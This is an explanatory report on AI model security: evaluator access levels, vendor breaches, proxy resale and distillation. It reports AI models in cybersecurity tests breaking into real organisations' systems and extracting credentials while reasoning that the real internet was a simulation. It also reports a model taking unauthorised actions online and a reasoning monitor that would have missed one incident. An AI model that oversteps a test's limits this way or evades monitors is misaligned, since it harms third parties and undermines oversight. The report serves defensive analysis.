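Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. METR sends records from most of its systems to a central monitor that checks for hijacked accounts and unusual access to data, and it escalates alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. The developer has its own record of requests to the model, but only METR knows which employee made each one, so an investigator would need records from both. Reading logs takes staff time. It also somewhat reduces the evaluator's independence, because a developer that studies the requests can see what the evaluator is looking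 for.

*Removing access* on the day the work ends stops former staff and finished projects from keeping it. METR says its ordinary procedures handle the vast majority of changes and periodic reviews catch the rest. But the evaluator then can't recheck a result a month later. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version of a model so that others can repeat the tests. A developer could reopen the account on request, though repeating the test would then depend on the developer's goodwill.

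All this is METR's description of itself. Outside experts advise it on security, it is tested and audited at least once a year, and it holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning that an accountant examined the design of its controls on a particular date. That is weaker than evidence that the controls worked for a year. A developer could learn more by asking for the current list of users and comparing it with its own record of requests.

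### How much an evaluator should see

Narrow scope suits a contractor with a defined job better than an evaluator, who is looking for problems that nobody has located yet. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to describe this conflict between rigour and security. (These rate access, whereas the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* rate confidence in an audit.)

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it learns from the developer | Main gain | Main added risk |
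|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training and turn filters off | Outline of the training topics, the model's standing instructions, how well its safeguards perform | Finds obvious weaknesses | Somebody misuses an unguarded model |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on its own data and see the probability of each word | How the developer ran its own tests | More precise estimates, and abilities that ordinary questions miss | The evaluator works out the model's size and design |
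| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Best chance of finding hidden behaviour | The evaluator reconstructs parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

An example shows what AL2 adds. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An AL1 evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. An AL2 evaluator can feed in that answer and read its probability directly. (This works for wording the evaluator has thought of, so it does not replace open-ended questioning.)

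How long evaluators have access matters as much as how deep that access is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues build that minimum into every level of access. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators in a hurry tend to reuse old tests because they can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

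Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible now, because developers can keep the model on their own servers and add confidentiality agreements, audit trails and divided duties. That seems right about theft. AL3 is harder to judge, because outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model when the paper was written. But the paper mostly discusses leaks, theft and deliberate misuse by evaluators, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 began with careless evaluators. Those incidents required only a model with its usual filters off, which AL1 already includes.

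A developer can also give an evaluator broad access but restrict what it publishes. METR recently spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement protects secrets while still letting the evaluator see them, but readers have to take more of the argument on METR's word.

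### Claude Mythos Preview and a vendor's environment

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, through a vendor's environment. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through that environment. It did not confirm who the outsiders were, how they got in or what they did.

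If Bloomberg is right, the effectiveness of Anthropic's limits on who could use the model depended on how well the vendor controlled its own accounts. A request sent through a vendor's environment looks like the vendor's work, whoever typed it. Individual accounts tied to approved devices would make unauthorized use harder, but the vendor has to enforce those too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security campaign that began in early April, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It acknowledges that the campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

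### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated company networks in which developers test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, called the "flag". Developers run these tests without the safeguards they put on their public models, to measure everything the model can do. The tests are therefore safe only if the model can't reach any real systems.

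After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In the most serious incident, the models extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

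In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that the connection was unintentional. Irregular also says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a client could not safely assume that every environment was offline. Neither company says who was responsible for checking.

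Each company also made its own mistake. Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where a model could look for the flag. Irregular gave one fictional target a name that matched a real web address, and its background check missed the match. Some models that had trouble reaching the fictional company attacked the real one.

Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for a principal that picked the vendor and removed the safeguards, but it doesn't settle how much Irregular is to blame. The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to any of this.

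OpenAI and Meta, also Irregular clients, have each said that one of their models attacked a real system during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular has not given a total. It says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account.

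### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

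Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had read a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, it would have had to read about 39 percent of the runs and recognise the attack.

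Real incidents are hard to recognise in these tests because the models are supposed to be hacking. Irregular says ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in them. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms for six real cases. When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others that were as serious.

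Testing the connection would have been much easier. The machines were presumably online in many runs in which the model never strayed, so a short program that tried to load an outside web page before each run would probably have found the problem on the first day.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules, which it published on 31 August. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, the evaluator should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, to find holes in the environment. Every exercise has to be solvable, since a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way to reach it. A live monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise must alert a human and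 stop any run that crosses them.

Under the rules, evaluators should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of the old wording, "You do not have internet access". When the old wording was false, it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Evaluators have often lacked the time for these checks. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A connection test fits easily into that window, but a thorough attempt to break out of the environment may not. Developers that want both will have to give evaluators more time, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

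Later findings about the incidents strengthen the case for isolation because they show that an evaluator can't count on the model to stop itself. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that they were on the real internet. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

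Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but a monitor that examined the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A record of network connections is less vulnerable to this error because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

Some tests need internet access. In August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. The institute could not use a sealed environment for that test, so it had to rely entirely on the limits in the instructions and on the live monitor.

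Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. That permission should protect them from the kind of dispute that followed the OpenAI dismissals. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. (METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate work.)

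### Ninety-six databases

Removing access late can be worse than granting too much of it. In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. He and his twin brother Muneeb worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them.

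The company fired both brothers during an online meeting on 18 February 2025. According to the Justice Department, they immediately began attacking the systems and deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours. The department does not explain how they still had access.

Closing the accounts before the meeting started would have prevented most of this. It is an unpleasant way to treat people, who may learn from a locked screen that they have lost their jobs, and it requires a list of every account, shared password and key they hold. But waiting until the evening, or until the next periodic review, gives an angry administrator plenty of time to do damage. A company can also require a second person to approve large deletions, which would protect the data at other times too.

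Earlier safeguards had failed too. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without authorisation and had received prison sentences. The company fired them when it discovered Sohaib's conviction, but by then they already had access to its systems. Two weeks before the firing, Sohaib had looked up the password of somebody who had filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles job discrimination, and passed it to his brother. Somebody then used it to get into that person's email. The system should not have stored passwords in readable form, and few employees of a software supplier need to see any.

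The data sat on the contractor's servers, so the agencies had in effect delegated vetting and removal along with the work, and they could do little about any of this from outside.

### Keys held by Fireworks AI

Vendors also hold *keys*, strings of characters that let software log in without a person and give access to anyone who has them. Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder used them to reach keys that customers had stored with the company.

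ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that the intruder got into Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Uber's vendor Fireworks noticed the problem, and that Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Uber then cut its data connections to Fireworks, according to Reuters' *Uber says US drivers' license data stolen in data breach*. The stolen data included names, addresses and driving licence numbers. Uber has notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

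Uber had built a storage area specifically for this vendor's work, and the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. It had also turned on alerts, but none went off because the intruder used valid credentials and the vendor's normal connection.

An alert or limit based on volume might have worked better. If the vendor had needed at most 2,000 drivers' records a day and Uber's system had refused to release more, the intruder could have copied at most about 6,000 records from 7 to 9 October. However, a legitimate rush of work would hit the same limit. Deleting records once the vendor had processed them would also have left less to steal.

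Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a worse problem with separation. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, recounts that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. A key that seems to open one room is much more dangerous if there are more keys inside. (Uber, Cursor and the software company Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.)

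Customers also had to act on incomplete information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* recounts that Fireworks first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. Fireworks later found that some had been affected, and it did not notify Notion until 2 November. A customer that hears of a breach at a vendor should replace its keys without waiting to learn whether the intruder took them.

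Disabling stolen keys quickly matters because thieves test them quickly. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a wave of attacks on at least 14 AI platforms, after which the security firm Wiz traced the stolen keys of two companies. In both cases somebody tried the key within 30 minutes. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other, and charges across the two cases exceeded $100,000 at list prices. Keys that expired daily would have stopped working before the heavy use began, unless the thief could go back to the platform for new ones.

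According to SecurityWeek, an earlier breach at Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI, led the company to tell customers in May 2026 to replace the keys they used with it. At least one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious jumps in usage.

### Which step failed

| Case | Main failure | Other weak steps | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, if Bloomberg is right | Named users: outsiders got in through a vendor | Not public | Not public |
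| Irregular | Separation: the test machines were online | Scope, because the instructions set no limits; logs, because nobody spotted the attacks for months | The test machines had no access to Anthropic's internal systems or customer data |
| Government databases | Removal: the brothers could still delete data after their dismissal | Vetting and scope | Little, since they had several hours |
| Fireworks AI and Uber | Logs: valid credentials set off no alert | Removal, because Uber heard three days after the vendor noticed | Separation from Uber's other systems |
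| Fireworks AI and Cursor | Separation: the stored records contained more credentials | Scope of the key | The tampered extension was available for only about 11 hours |

Of the intermediaries, only the Akhter brothers set out to do harm. Irregular made a mistake and Fireworks was a victim, so harsher penalties would have helped only by making them more careful. The principals could have found some of these faults themselves. Anthropic could have tried to reach the internet from a test machine, and Cursor could have searched its records for passwords before giving a vendor the key. Uber's problem was harder to find in advance because the vendor's credentials were working as Uber had intended.

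## Resale of access to AI models

Even with hosted access, a developer's customers can let other people use their accounts, and resellers do this as a business. Some resellers are cloud companies that the developer has approved. Others are *proxies*, which have no agreement with the developer and pass strangers' requests to the model through accounts they control.

### From the customer to the model

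Suppose a programmer asks a model to find weak points in banking software. If the programmer has a direct account with the model's developer, the developer has a name and a payment card on file and can usually read the request. It still has to guess the purpose, because a bank's security team and a thief might type the same words.

The programmer's employer might instead buy access through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock runs Anthropic's Claude and other companies' models on Amazon's machines. AWS knows who the customer is and collects the payment. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or answers under this kind of hosting, except for certain models.

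When a user reaches a model through a proxy, the developer receives the user's text, but the name, payment details and internet address belong to the proxy or to somebody whose account the proxy is using.

| Route | Who knows the user? | Who can read the prompts and answers? | Who collects the user's payment? | Who asks about the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The developer | The developer, unless it has agreed not to keep them | The developer | The developer, if it becomes suspicious |
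| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's automated systems and, for some models, its staff | AWS | Anthropic, through a form before first use; AWS, if it suspects misuse |
| Another company's app | The app's owner | The app's owner and usually the developer | The app's owner | The app's owner, if anybody |
| Proxy | The proxy, if anybody | The proxy and usually the developer | The proxy | Probably nobody |

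Anthropic may therefore see more of the traffic through an unauthorised proxy than of the traffic through Bedrock. It is still better off with Bedrock, because AWS has a contract with the customer and can question the customer or suspend their access. With a proxy, only the operator could link the traffic to a person, and the operator has little reason to help.

The form in the Bedrock row is a light check. Customers normally describe their intended use once per account and then receive access automatically, according to Classmethod's Japanese guide *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください*.

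### What authorised resellers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer build Claude into a product for its own users, but forbid it to resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. The difference between building a product and reselling is slight when the product is little more than a chat window. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and use. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also allow customers to build products on its models but forbid them to resell or lease access to an account.

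Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who buy access to Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and to users of products built on Claude. It forbids unauthorised proxying, training other models on Claude's answers without permission, and giving access to people in regions Anthropic does not serve.

Anthropic also runs a programme for business partners. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* gives members no right to resell, but it does require them to keep accurate records and open them to an auditor on reasonable notice, until a year after the agreement ends. Partners must also report a security incident affecting Anthropic's confidential information within 72 hours, and any government investigation of themselves immediately.

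Those duties concern the partner's own conduct. The agreement doesn't set out a procedure for checking the identity of a partner's customers or require the partner to report suspicious ones, although contracts with individual resellers may do both. Anthropic also directly requires US government customers who buy through a reseller to follow its usage and region policies and answer its requests for information.

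### Thirty days of prompts

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to see more of what cloud customers were doing. An earlier edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the previous arrangement. Software looked for harmful content, and AWS might share the resulting statistics with developers, but it did not store prompts and answers or share them with developers.

Anthropic required that all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be retained for 30 days. AWS said in its launch announcement that this would let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that can't be seen in any single exchange. The data would leave AWS's systems, and Anthropic's staff might read some of it.

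Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because model developers could not see their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that a German user called the data-sharing requirement a deal breaker, and that another customer asked how it could lawfully send health data to Anthropic under a contract that covered only AWS. Security teams had received no advance notice. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Anthropic could revoke access through its reseller, but doing so also cut off lawful customers.

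By November the arrangement had changed. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS reviews the content itself and does not currently support sharing it with developers. Under the newer edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and people may review flagged requests. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another option for eligible businesses, which keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

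These changes address much of the privacy complaint, but they also limit how much misuse anyone can detect. AWS can compare accounts on its own platform, but a misuse campaign that also uses Anthropic's direct service and Google's cloud may look small on each. If the new system examines each customer's data separately, it could miss a pattern of misuse spread across fifty companies that it could catch within one.

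### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the proxies that Chinese developers use instead, which they call *transfer stations*. A customer connects its software to the proxy's server and pays in yuan through a Chinese payment app. The price is usually one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, and discounts range from 70 to 90 percent.

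Proxies can charge so little partly because they get accounts cheaply. Suppliers collect free trial credits, misuse discounts, or split one flat-rate subscription among many users. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that some resellers also send requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. Under Anthropic's terms, the company running the chatbot would owe the fees for those requests. Willison wants developers to offer strict spending caps, which would limit the company's losses without anyone having to identify the reseller.

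A proxy can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, or make money by keeping the prompts and answers and selling them. Several Chinese developers say the discounted access serves to attract customers and the real profit comes from the logs. Qian treats systematic sale of logs as unverified, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reported it as an established part of the business. Collections of Claude's reasoning do circulate online, but their source is unclear. Even if a proxy never sells its logs, its customers have given a stranger whatever was in their prompts, which for programmers often includes their employer's source code.

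The trade is hard to shut down because few participants run more than one or two parts of it. One group supplies accounts, another runs the proxy, and others resell to individual customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the proxy replaces it with another from a pool. In the earlier formula, r is 1 because dismissal is certain, but V, the future business at stake, is only the cost of another account.

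Qian relied on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, which are better evidence of how the market works than of its size. She argues that the market matters well beyond China, because somebody seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same route. That person's requests would reach the model's developer from the same address as those of many ordinary programmers.

### The shadow API audit

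Software sends requests to a model through an API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *shadow API* for a service that sells access to a company's models in places the company does not serve, uses its own credentials, and does not disclose where it sends the requests.

Among 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences, 92 projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. A search for the same addresses elsewhere led to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

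Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each service and compared the results with those from the official APIs. Qian and Tom's Hardware both wrongly report that the audit covered all 17 services.

One test compared answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 46 percent, matched a model other than the one advertised. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on servers they controlled, it wrongly flagged a server running the advertised model 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 combinations would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

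In six of the eleven mismatches, the model supplied matched a plainly weaker model or one without the reasoning mode the customer had ordered. In another it matched an older version, and in the other four it matched a larger or newer model from the same family. The method may misidentify the substitute. Two services' versions of GPT-5 matched a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small could hardly score so well.

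The worst results came from a model that passed the identity test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 percent of questions from a medical exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37 percent through each of the three services. On a legal test, it scored at least 40 points lower through the services than through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned down to save money. The services' scores are so similar that they may also share a supplier, but the tests don't show whether they do.

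Price had no detectable relationship with the loss of accuracy, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected with only 24 combinations.

Shadow APIs can also mislead safety researchers. Under one attack meant to bypass safeguards, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with about 0.67 through the three services. A researcher who used one of them would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

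### Sixteen million exchanges

Proxies also give competitors a way to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

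| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Basis for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
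| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The announcement includes no response from the laboratories.

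Even if Anthropic correctly identified who sent the requests, it still had to infer why. Engineers at a rival laboratory might use Claude to write ordinary software. Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but an ordinary heavy user might do that too. DeepSeek's requests are stronger evidence of intent because DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which is much more useful for training a model than for getting work done.

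The counts may also include some requests unrelated to distillation. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two or estimate how much any of the laboratories' models improved.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, because the three laboratories are its competitors and their models look less impressive if they depend on Claude. Anthropic also supports controls on exporting chips to China, and argues that the laboratories' rapid progress should not count as evidence against those controls because much of it came from American models. These interests don't make the accusation false, but they are a good reason for someone outside Anthropic to examine the records.

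### Why one request looks innocent

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of real analysts might send something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all focused on the same narrow skill.

Looking at one account at a time may not help much either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or about 22 a day if spread over a month, which is not unusual for a programmer. Developers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated wording. Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts had all three.

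This method would fail if a laboratory bought a proxy's logs instead, because the requests would have come from programmers doing real work. The traffic would contain no sign that somebody planned to train a model on the answers.

### Checks on customers and their costs

Fraud is rare, so pattern detection has the same problem with false alarms as the monitoring of hacking tests. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its system catches 90 percent of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging only 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 honest ones. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would close more than two honest accounts for every fraudulent one.

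Asking flagged customers for more evidence is fairer. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that the company applies the check selectively, for certain uses or when an account raises concerns. Most people therefore avoid the check, but honest users who are flagged still have to hand over sensitive documents, and some may not have the right ones.

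Identity checks also create a market for identities. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks on behalf of account sellers. In an earlier black market for a different company's eye-scanning scheme, sellers charged less than $30 for a scan. If a verified identity cost $30, verifying a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000. A large laboratory could afford that, but a proxy that sells access at a 90 percent discount might not be able to. The people recruited to pass the checks could later find that somebody had opened bank accounts in their names.

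Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences give honest researchers a reason to identify themselves, because approved customers can use its models with adjusted safeguards. But Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. The extra work falls on students and small companies, which tend to have the least money and staff to deal with it.

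Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing them could reveal a network that looks minor to each company. It could also lead every company to ban someone because of one company's mistake, particularly if the indicator is an internet address that many people share. Companies can reduce that risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to review an account rather than close it, and by telling each other when they clear somebody. They can usually share internet addresses and payment patterns without sharing customers' prompts.

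Zhang and colleagues also propose reducing demand for proxies through academic discounts, sponsored access, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the official queries. As with chips, a legal supply lowers the price an illegal seller can charge. They suggest that developers offer a simple way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. This would help customers, but it would also let proxies that serve the genuine model prove that they do.
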